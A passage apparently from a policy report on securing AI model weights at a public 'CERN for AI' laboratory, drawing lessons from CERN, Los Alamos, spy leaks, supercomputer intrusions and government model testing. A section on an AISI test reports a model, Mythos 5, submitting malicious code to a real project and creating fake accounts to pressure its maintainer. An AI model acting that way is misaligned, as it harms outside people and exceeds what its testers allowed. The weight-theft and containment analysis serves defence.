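Some physicists gave much smaller numbers. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain that nobody should take such a number at face value, because it is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake.

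Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall risk is then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second covers the possibility that it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then

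P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The table shows how the result depends on each number.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
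| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Reducing the reported risk from one in a billion to one in 10^40 makes almost no difference. Reducing the chance that the argument is flawed helps a great deal, and the best way is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's study layers its arguments in this way, and Ord and colleagues praise it for that. The layers are not fully independent, however, because the same two people worked them all out.

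Serious flaws in scientific papers are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones do. The strangelet study used to defend RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

The safety case for RHIC contained a flaw. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had not survived. Even in a very dangerous universe, people on the few planets that happened to survive would see the same history. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in 10^12 per year, but RHIC had already been running for five years.

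The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. A physicist can reply that a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make a disaster likely, especially one that would require several unlikely theories to be true. If that risk were one in a trillion, the original estimate would hardly change. Ord and colleagues answer that anyone using such a low number has to justify it, and that CERN's review did not. They have shown that the published numbers were too confident, not that the LHC was dangerous. The LHC's years of safe operation don't settle the question, because a machine with a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have run safely too.

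### What an AI laboratory could copy

CERN's interlocks are the easiest part to copy. When a technician opens a cabinet in a weight enclave, an interlock could stop the servers inside from loading the model until that person has left and returned a token. The outbound data connection could depend on a constant signal from the monitoring system, so that it closes if monitoring fails. A separate circuit with no software could also close it, in case an attacker has taken over the computers.

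The laboratory should also work out how quickly each kind of loss could happen. Under a tight cap on outgoing data, sending out a large model takes weeks or months, so people have time to investigate. An encryption key can be sent in a fraction of a second, so only an automatic system could stop it.

CERN's engineers can let the machine stop automatically because restarting it is routine. Refilling the ring and bringing the beams back to full energy takes about half an hour. An AI laboratory could make stopping a training run similarly routine by saving checkpoints often and practising restarts, which would give managers less reason to ignore a warning.

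A laboratory could also write a safety case, a document that explains why a model is safe to train or host, and have outsiders review it before work starts. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team make the assessment while another tries to prove it wrong. To avoid the weakness of the collider reviews, member governments should choose the second team from people who do not depend on the laboratory for their jobs or research. The second team would also need enough time to finish before start-up, which Kent did not have.

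The flawed-argument formula matters even more for AI, because safety arguments there are weaker than in physics. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, or 11 times the original estimate. These numbers are illustrative, but a 1 in 10 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic for AI, which has no equivalent of the tested physical laws that support the LHC's safety argument.

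Before the 2008 accident, CERN underestimated how much helium could escape, despite decades of experience and well-understood equipment. An AI laboratory will probably make larger errors in estimating its worst case, so it should build in more capacity than that estimate requires.

### Where the comparison fails

A beam is gone a fraction of a millisecond after the dump magnets fire, whatever happened before. Switching off an AI site stops the copy of the model running there, but not a copy that has already left and is running on someone else's machines.

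AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. If n similar trials pass without a disaster, a standard statistical rule puts the risk per trial below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of 10^31 LHC programmes, so the limit for the LHC is almost zero. For 100 frontier models released without a catastrophe, it is 3%. Even that limit applies only if the next model is like the previous ones, and developers build each new model to do things that earlier ones could not.

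CERN's entry booths protect people from the machine, so the laboratory can let in anyone with the right training and a reason to be there. During one five-day stop in 2011, people passed through the LHC's entrances 10,806 times. A weight enclave has to guard the model weights against the people who enter, and its staff could not escort 2,000 passages a day. CERN can also publish the details of its sensors and relays because this does not make the beam more dangerous, whereas publishing the same details about an enclave would help a thief.

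Most importantly, CERN's engineers protect against accidents rather than deliberate attacks. They can estimate how often a power supply fails and add a backup, because the two are unlikely to fail together. A thief would look for a way to defeat both, wait until an interlock is switched off for a test, or bribe the person who holds the tokens. In 2011, the LHC's steering system acted on a wrong reading from a faulty monitor. That error was random, but an intruder would choose the false reading least likely to set off the alarm.

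## What public laboratories have kept secure, and what they have not

CERN can let thousands of outsiders into its buildings because it has very little that a thief could use. Other public institutions guard nuclear weapon designs, hacking tools or access to unreleased AI models, and some have caused great damage by losing secrets. Their records are the best available evidence of how a public AI laboratory would cope with a dangerous model.

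### CERN's ban on secret work

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) forbids CERN from doing "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. The laboratory has a stricter duty to be open than its member states, which can withhold any information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

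Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who did much of the work to set up CERN, believed that science had to be free of military involvement. In an informal history of the founding, Seifert says that Amaldi gave up fission research in 1942 to stay out of the war effort. In 1946 he turned down a professorship in Chicago, shocked by the secrecy that military interest had brought to physics there. Isidor Rabi, the American physicist who took the proposal to UNESCO, had different aims in Seifert's account. He saw a laboratory without reactors as a way to revive European science and include West Germany without helping anyone build a bomb. Seifert calls this history a patchwork of inferences, and the American motives are probably its least certain part.

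CERN's founders did not have to work out how to guard dangerous results, because they chose a subject that produces hardly any. An AI laboratory that copied their publication rule might have to publish even dangerous models, since a model's weights are arguably a result of its work. It could write an exception for such models into its founding treaty, but it might be unable to add one later. CERN's Convention requires every member state to accept an amendment in writing, so a single government could block a move towards secrecy.

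A peaceful-purposes clause can guide what an institute's staff agree to work on, but it does little to control how others use the results. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, declares that its results are for peaceful purposes only, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). Any government can still read a published paper and use it for something else.

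### Visitors, and the break with Russia

CERN has fewer than 3,000 staff, but about 12,000 visiting scientists use its machines and data. A visitor normally belongs to a university or institute that has joined one of the experiments. The team leader there vouches for the visitor, and CERN then issues a badge and a computer account. Anyone who needs to go underground takes safety courses first. CERN doesn't require a government security clearance, and many visitors do most of their work remotely.

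After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status. They later decided not to renew CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. About 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost access. Russian citizens who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay, and CERN kept its separate agreement with the Dubna institute, which is itself an international organisation.

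CERN took 33 months to break with Russian institutes, and until then hundreds of their employees could go on working with it. This did little harm, because they could learn almost nothing that CERN wouldn't eventually publish. An AI laboratory that hosted a dangerous model would have to cut off a hostile member's staff within hours, and would need rules for doing so before any crisis. It would also have to decide whether to exclude people by employer or by nationality. CERN went by employer, which is fairer to individuals but lets someone regain access by changing jobs.

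### Why openness costs CERN little

A thief who copied all of CERN's measurements of the Higgs boson, the particle discovered there in 2012, could not sell them or use them to build a weapon. Repeating the measurements would take another giant collider. Even antimatter, CERN's most alarming product, is harmless in the amounts made there. All the antimatter CERN has ever produced would power a light bulb for only a few minutes.

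The main LHC experiments also release much of their data to the public, starting about five years after collecting it. Some of CERN's equipment, such as electronics that withstand radiation, has military uses, and export laws cover part of it. But a hostile state would gain far less from this equipment than from a model that finds software flaws.

CERN's openness has let intruders in. In September 2008, around the time of the Large Hadron Collider's first beams, hackers defaced a website for one of its detectors. They didn't disturb the collider, whose controls CERN keeps separate from its office network. CERN protects the few systems where an intruder could cause an accident and accepts more risk elsewhere.

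In October 2026 CERN announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral to build a "Large Physics Model", which they will train on billions of simulated proton collisions. CERN wants to share its capabilities with other physicists. An open laboratory can easily host a model like this, because someone who stole it would mainly gain a better way to reconstruct particle tracks.

### Los Alamos as a host

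Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is the clearest example of a public laboratory that hosts a frontier developer's model. In August 2025 it announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), which it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share Venado to study problems such as how plutonium ages.

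A computer on a classified network can't send questions to OpenAI's servers, so the laboratory needed the model's weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* had described a plan for OpenAI and Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" together. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and GPU chips, so its capacity is less than 0.2% of Colossus 2's. That is plenty to run a model but far too little to train a new frontier model.

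Los Alamos already had much of what the draft SL5 standard would require a company to put in place, including armed guards, a classified network and staff vetted by the federal government. US law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone writes them down, and people who leak them can go to prison.

There is no public sign that anyone has stolen o3 from Los Alamos, but this is weak evidence that the laboratory could protect a more dangerous model. OpenAI was already selling access to o3 when the laboratory announced its copy, and by late 2026 the model was old. A foreign intelligence service had little reason to risk exposing a recruit or a secret software flaw to steal it.

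In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons, opened a cloud system for secret weapons data that Amazon helped it set up. The agency plans to run its first projects there under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI (NNSA, 2026). The system will connect distant laboratories, factories and other sites, which should help them work together but could also give an intruder at one site a path to the others.

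Horwath (2026) reported that Los Alamos and Sandia would lead 13 projects in Trump's Genesis Mission, on subjects including fusion energy and nuclear fuel. NNSA (2026) has also announced two new supercomputers for Los Alamos, one called Mission for classified work and one called Vision for open research. A multinational AI laboratory could similarly keep one machine for visitors and another for dangerous models, as long as it never moved a dangerous model to the open machine for convenience.

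### What the weapons laboratories have lost

Wartime Los Alamos was multinational. About two dozen scientists came from Britain, and the Americans accepted British assurances that they were trustworthy. One of them, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. He confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union had tested a close copy. Relying on another country's clearances was risky, but stricter rules on nationality would not have excluded Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the laboratory who also passed bomb secrets to the Soviets.

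A later case at Los Alamos shows how a trusted employee can defeat an isolated network. In the 1990s the scientist Wen Ho Lee moved nuclear weapons codes from the classified network to an open one and copied them to portable tapes. The laboratory failed to notice for years. Investigators discovered the copying in 1999 and never recovered some of the tapes. Prosecutors brought 59 charges but did not show that Lee had given the files to anyone. He pleaded guilty to one charge, and the judge apologised for the nine months he had spent in solitary confinement. The government treated him so harshly that some Asian American scientists avoided the weapons laboratories.

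On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They cut through three fences and reached the outer wall of the building that holds the main US store of highly enriched uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered on the concrete. The Energy Department's inspector general found that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months and that guards had become used to false alarms. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.

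The activists never got inside the building. Still, Y-12 had more money, stronger legal protection and more armed guards than a new research institution is likely to have, and its security failed because of neglected repairs and ignored alarms. Staff at an AI site with thousands of sensors and frequent hardware faults could develop the same habits.

Attackers have also entered the weapons agency's computers. In July 2025 hackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations, including NNSA. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China. The Energy Department said the hackers had reached a very small number of its systems, partly because it kept most of its documents in Microsoft's cloud, which didn't have the flaw. No classified information is known to have been lost. The SolarWinds attackers had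 reached the department's business networks in 2020 with a similar result.

### Stolen hacking tools

Government hacking tools resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), copied a collection of the agency's hacking tools and gave it to WikiLeaks. The CIA's own reviewers estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure could hold several frontier models. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material. The tools were on an isolated network, but its users shared administrator passwords and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the CIA might never have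 found out.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost hacking tools at about the same time. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. A month later, in May 2017, attackers used that tool in WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

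These agencies had cleared staff, secret budgets and their own expert hackers. Their losses suggest that protecting a network from outsiders isn't enough if people inside can copy files freely. The draft SL5 standard's rules on signed programs and two-person approval address this weakness. A public AI laboratory would need these rules even if it recruited its whole security team from an intelligence agency.

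### University supercomputing centres

In most countries, public supercomputers belong to universities or research institutes. These institutions have far more experience than weapons laboratories in running large numbers of chips for outside users, but much less in keeping secrets.

In May 2020 several European computing centres shut out their users after discovering intruders. The centres included the one in Edinburgh that ran ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, Germany's Jülich research centre and the Swiss national centre in Lugano. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported that attackers had moved from one centre to another with stolen login credentials. The attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency on some machines. ARCHER's operators made every user replace their passwords and login keys.

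In 2004 an intruder in Sweden entered American supercomputing centres after replacing login programs with versions that recorded passwords. The method worked again in 2020 because supercomputing centres still depended on the same login arrangements.

A researcher usually connects from a laptop to a login computer that is open to the internet. The researcher may use the same key at several centres, so someone who steals it from one can try it at the others. Once logged in, the thief looks like an ordinary user. Many people share the login computer and can run their own programs on it, so the thief may be able to exploit a flaw in the operating system and take control. The thief can then collect other users' passwords as they log in and use them to enter the next centre.

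The risk of a stolen login grows with the number of users. If each user has a 0.1% chance per year of having their login stolen, a centre with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of at least one stolen login each year, while an enclave with 20 users has a 2% chance. Requiring a second proof of identity would reduce both figures.

The networks are also fast, because physicists and climate scientists need to move huge files, so the size of a model's weights offers little of the protection against theft that it does elsewhere. Over a research link of 100 gigabits per second, someone could copy out a 10-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, compared with 116 days under a cap of 1 megabyte per second. The transfer might not look unusual at a centre where users send out terabytes every day.

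Managers of these centres have made reasonable choices for their usual work, since a stolen weather simulation does little harm and strict checks would delay thousands of scientists every day. The same choices would be reckless for a dangerous model. Separate login systems, fewer users and slower outgoing links could fix much of the problem, but a centre with these changes would no longer work like an academic supercomputing centre.

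The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint research programme between its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to protect model weights. In it, the government asks companies and universities how to detect an intruder moving between accelerators, and which protections operators could add to existing sites. The wording suggests that in January 2026 the government was still looking for a workable design.

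### Government institutes that test unreleased models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company can't easily judge whether its model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon if its testers aren't allowed to know how such weapons work.

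AISI tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). It had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Published accounts of its work describe remote access to models that stay on the developers' machines, so AISI has mostly used frontier models rather than hosted them.

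Remote access can still go deep. AISI says that it and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received non-public tools and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three kinds:

| Kind of access | What the tester can do | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Misuse of a version that doesn't refuse |
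| Grey-box | Also see some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Working out details of the design |
| White-box | Examine all the internal computations and train the model further | Theft of the weights or tampering |

A tester can do some white-box work without receiving the weights. The developer provides an interface through which the tester requests particular internal numbers or submits examples for further training. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining such an interface with accounts that expire automatically, records of every action, and access only to what each test needs. They warn that the more advanced privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for reliable use on large models.

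Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, and "access persistence", when an account keeps working after the test ends. They consulted 39 experts for the project, which Google supported, but considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators. Regulators have legal powers that private testers lack and may have reasons of their own to keep what they learn.

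The United States has given its intelligence services a larger role. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for protections against cyberattack and dishonest insiders, and the head of the NSA decides which models it covers. In August an NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

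Outsiders can't judge how good the protections are. The government finished the detailed rules in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. That would provide a useful check, but secrets could also leak from each new assessor.

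A public institution abroad also depends on American permission. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before their release because it wanted to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and a laboratory with twenty member states could expect less trust.

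### A testing accident in London

AISI had its own security failure in July 2026. It was testing models' hacking abilities with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. During the tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

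The model didn't have to break out to reach the internet, because AISI deliberately allowed access as part of the test, according to its technical report, which the programmer Willison quotes. In Anthropic's own incidents, the connection was a mistake. AISI allowed access because a hacking test without the internet may underestimate what a model can do, but it was relying on the model to leave real people alone.

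After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also began adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network connections. The developer had kept the weights, which removed most of the risk of theft, but AISI still needed its own containment. Any public laboratory that queried a dangerous model with its safeguards off would need containment too.

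### Which features predict good security

Isolation has the clearest evidence in its favour. The US weapons agency runs its office and classified networks under the same owner and laws, with many of the same staff. Hackers are known to have reached its office systems in 2020 and 2025, while the known losses of its most valuable secrets came mainly through insiders. The comparison is imperfect because a government is more likely to hide a break-in on a classified network. But it fits the rest of the record, in which university centres with open logins suffered repeated intrusions.

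Security clearances help less than one might expect given their cost. Lee, Schulte and Snowden had all passed government investigations. Vetting probably stopped other people who would have leaked, but nobody can count them. It works best when the site also limits what each cleared person can copy, which neither Los Alamos in the 1990s nor the CIA in 2016 did well enough. Clearance files can also be stolen. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken records of background investigations covering more than 21 million people, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find employees to blackmail.

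An institution's mission affects whether its staff tolerate these limits. People who join a weapons laboratory expect to leave their phones outside and ask permission to move a file, whereas those who join a university centre expect quick access and will press managers to provide it. But even a mission centred on security doesn't keep guards alert when years pass without an attack, as Y-12 showed.

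A laboratory can't investigate foreign spies or arrest thieves by itself. CERN's Convention provides for legal immunities but not a police force or an intelligence service. A treaty laboratory for AI would have to rely on the police and intelligence services of its host and other members, and would get the most help from governments that trusted all the other members.

Public ownership alone isn't a sign of good security. CERN, the weapons laboratories and most university centres are public, and their protection ranges from a badge and a password to armed guards. Governments can also give private firms security clearances and the use of secure buildings. A contractor runs Los Alamos, and *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies would run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for the most sensitive US secrets.

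The record also does not show that public institutions are worse at security than companies. Much of the evidence against public institutions exists because inspectors, courts and legislators released it. A company can often keep a break-in quiet unless the law requires disclosure or the thief reveals it, so a longer list of public failures may partly reflect better reporting.

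## Proposals for a public institution that would host frontier models

People use the name "CERN for AI" for very different proposed institutions. Some would train frontier models, some would house other people's models in a secure building, and some would leave every model with its developer. The protection an institution needs depends mainly on whether it would keep a dangerous model's weights.

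### An open laboratory in Europe

On 2 December 2026, European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a summit in Paris. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland initiated it with the European Commission. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office (Élysée), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing for a university.

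EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Its private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, which is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. If each GPU is equivalent to an H100, Colossus 2 could supply a year's allocation in less than three days.

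EFAI is therefore unlikely to match the largest companies by training bigger models, and spies will have less reason to steal its weights. Its methods could be more valuable than its weights. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists reinforcement learning, AI agents, and "world models", which predict how an environment will change, among EFAI's early research priorities. If EFAI published a much better way to train agents, a company or state with a hundred times its computing power would gain more from the method than EFAI, because it could use it on a far larger scale. European governments may accept that for most discoveries, but not for one that makes models much better at breaking into computers.

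The press release describes EFAI as based on "open science", which can mean publishing only papers or also publishing code, data and weights. A laboratory that publishes only papers can still withhold a dangerous model, but one that has promised to publish weights would have to release the model or break its promise.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommended a more guarded institution in *Frontier AI initiative*. It was commenting on plans by France, Germany and the Commission for what was then called the European Frontier AI Initiative. The centre wanted the new laboratory to take on security-sensitive and "dual-use" research, meaning work with both civilian and military uses. It also warned that even research into making AI reliable would attract spies. A laboratory can do both open and secret research, but someone has to decide which rules apply to a project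 before it starts, because nobody can make a published result secret again.

The promised computers may also be a weakness. If they include national supercomputers, EFAI's weights will be on machines that other institutions run for thousands of users. Intruders broke into similar machines across Europe in 2020. EFAI could keep its most sensitive models off such machines, but it would then have to find computing power elsewhere.

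EFAI's founders plan to set it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets several EU countries run a project together. Under EU law, an assembly of members governs such a consortium and appoints its director. The assembly could stop a project, but it could not meet in time to respond to an alarm at night. The director or the head of security would need the power to act before the assembly meets and explain the decision afterwards.

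### A laboratory with two security tiers

The think tank's own design appeared earlier, in *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed dividing a European laboratory into two tiers. Most research would take place in the lower tier, at SL1 or SL2, where companies and other outsiders could take part. The upper tier, at SL3 or SL4, would be used for models that exceeded set danger thresholds and for some work on defence against cyberattacks and disinformation. It would also house a unit that collected reports of AI dangers and passed them to the authorities.

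Researchers would work in one central hub, preferably in an attractive city, and the chips would be on one to five campuses with plenty of land and clean power. Juijn and colleagues estimated the total cost at €31.5 billion over three years, including €13 billion for chips, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. The estimate has no separate item for security, so the cost of shielding, guards and vetting would have to come out of these sums or be added to them.

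*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that universities and companies across Europe carry out most lower-tier projects. The laboratory's own teams would do nearly all upper-tier work at a central facility, with very little outside collaboration. This arrangement has a political advantage because a country can receive money and research jobs without demanding a copy of a dangerous model.

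The laboratory would release less of a model as the danger increased:

| Danger | What outsiders would get | What the laboratory could still control |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The published weights | Nothing |
| Too high for publication | The weights, under licence to approved companies | Who receives them and on what terms |
| Extreme | Answers from a model on the laboratory's own machines | Every request |

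The middle stage is the hardest to defend. Every licensed company would have its own copy of the weights, and a thief could choose the one with the weakest security. If the laboratory and ten licensed companies each faced a 5% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft would be 43%. The laboratory would also earn licence fees when it judged a model safe enough to license. In their funding plan, Petropoulos and colleagues prefer licensing to having the laboratory sell access itself. They would have independent experts advise on releases and member governments approve the important ones, but those governments would also benefit from the income.

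The boundary between the tiers is also less clear than it looks. Juijn and colleagues give interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as an example of lower-tier research. That is reasonable for small or published models, but studying a dangerous model this way requires access to its weights and so belongs in the upper tier. Because the laboratory's main purpose is to make advanced AI trustworthy, its upper tier might have to be much larger than the design suggests.

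Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory's leaders choose a project's tier after a three-month trial period. For a training project, the leaders would have to choose before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The laboratory would have to classify each run by the most dangerous model it might produce, so many ambitious projects would start in the upper tier.

Juijn and colleagues expected attackers with budgets of up to $10 million and thought SL5, or a third tier, might become necessary later. Petropoulos and colleagues add a plan to change the laboratory's rules automatically when models reach certain capabilities, for example by requiring more security clearances. Changing the rules wouldn't rebuild a site, so the laboratory would need to build at least one site to the higher standard from the start.

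Member governments would control the laboratory through a board, with one political representative per country. A country's voting power would depend partly on the size of its contribution, and major decisions would need a large majority. An executive director would run the laboratory from day to day. Petropoulos and colleagues propose opening full membership first to EU countries and a few others, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members could join only the less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed on protected technology.

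Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that governments and companies can fund together, because it can be set up quickly. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it, while a treaty organisation could take years to create. But an EU body has less freedom to write its own rules on vetting staff than an organisation with its own treaty. Petropoulos and colleagues also want to avoid the nationality restrictions that EuroHPC placed on its hiring. The laboratory could then recruit good researchers more easily, but would have to clear more people whose home countries don't share security records with its members.

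### A merged project that starts with security

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes the more ambitious proposal that companies and countries gradually combine their frontier work in one civilian project, which would become the world's leading AI developer. A merged project could use all the good security engineers who are now divided among competing companies. If it was far ahead of everyone else, it could also slow down when something looked unsafe without losing its lead.

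Brundage calls the proposal the "5-4-5 Plan". Members would first protect model weights at SL5, then reach the highest of four levels of AI safety, and only then build AI at the highest of five levels of capability. Security comes first because pooling the best methods and chips before securing them would create an ideal target for thieves.

The members could begin without sharing their secrets. They would develop safer chips together and build shared sites where each company kept its own chips but used the same guards and power supply. Next, they would test each other's models and agree on conditions for training more capable ones. Brundage wants governments and the public to help decide what risk is acceptable, for example whether the next advance would justify a one in a million chance of catastrophe. After that, the members would combine their computing and methods.

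Brundage distinguishes keeping the weights secret from keeping the project secret. Outsiders could know how the project makes decisions and who can change a model's behaviour without being able to copy the model. Brundage also wants strong whistleblower protections and leaders whom the members can remove. Removing the weights would require "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved", so that no small group could take them quietly.

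This distinction is harder to maintain for training methods. If everyone on the project knows all the methods, one person can take them to a rival. Dividing them between teams reduces that risk, but fewer people can then tell whether the leaders are being honest about the whole project. Brundage would try this division but admits that it might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. In that case, the project would have to rely on having far more chips than its rivals.

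The plan would also give outside scientists more access than SL5 may allow. Brundage wants researchers around the world to study the internal computations of the most capable models, either on site or through special interfaces. The air gap in the later SL5 draft would rule out the interfaces. Even if the project made an exception, the cap on outgoing data would leave little bandwidth for each researcher. If 1,000 researchers shared 1 megabyte per second, each would wait 33 minutes for a 2-megabyte record of how the model processed one token.

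In the last stage, the project would share its AI with the world. People could use the strongest models remotely, perhaps with a limit on requests, and weaker models could run in small secure data centres or become public. RAND's design for sites that only run finished models might support some of this remote use, but not at the scale of a public service.

Brundage leaves open how members would vote and warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to delay the shared one. One suggestion is to have randomly chosen members of the public make some decisions, because they would have no company or government to favour. Brundage is also unsure whether to exclude military work. Excluding it would make the project easier to trust, but members might then keep separate military projects, which would undo part of the merger.

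### A gigafactory for the most sensitive work

The Future Society proposes a gigafactory at SL4 or SL5, while the other gigafactories could use SL2 or SL3. A gigafactory is a computing site for hire, so this proposal would create a secure place to work but not a research institution. Customers of the secure site would receive cryptographic evidence that their data was encrypted and that nobody had altered their model or software.

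The Future Society's best argument is that Europeans might persuade an American developer to let them host one of its most capable models if they had a site that met the highest security standard. With an ordinary site, they would probably only be able to query the model. Developers and governments increasingly require strong security before they share such models. Anthropic, for instance, first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

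In late July 2026 the EU invited bids to build seven AI gigafactories (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It had earlier planned up to five. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) values the call at €30 billion but notes that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. If each gigafactory has the planned 100,000 H100-equivalents, the seven together will have less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. The €30 billion is close to what Juijn and colleagues wanted to spend on a single institution.

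The Future Society's recommendation does not bind the EU or the bidders, so it will have no effect unless the contracts specify a security level. A bid that includes shielding and vetted guards will look expensive beside one that leaves them out. If the EU wants a site at SL4 or SL5, it should make that level compulsory for one of the seven sites and judge bids for that site separately. Adding the requirement after construction begins would cost more and might mean starting again.

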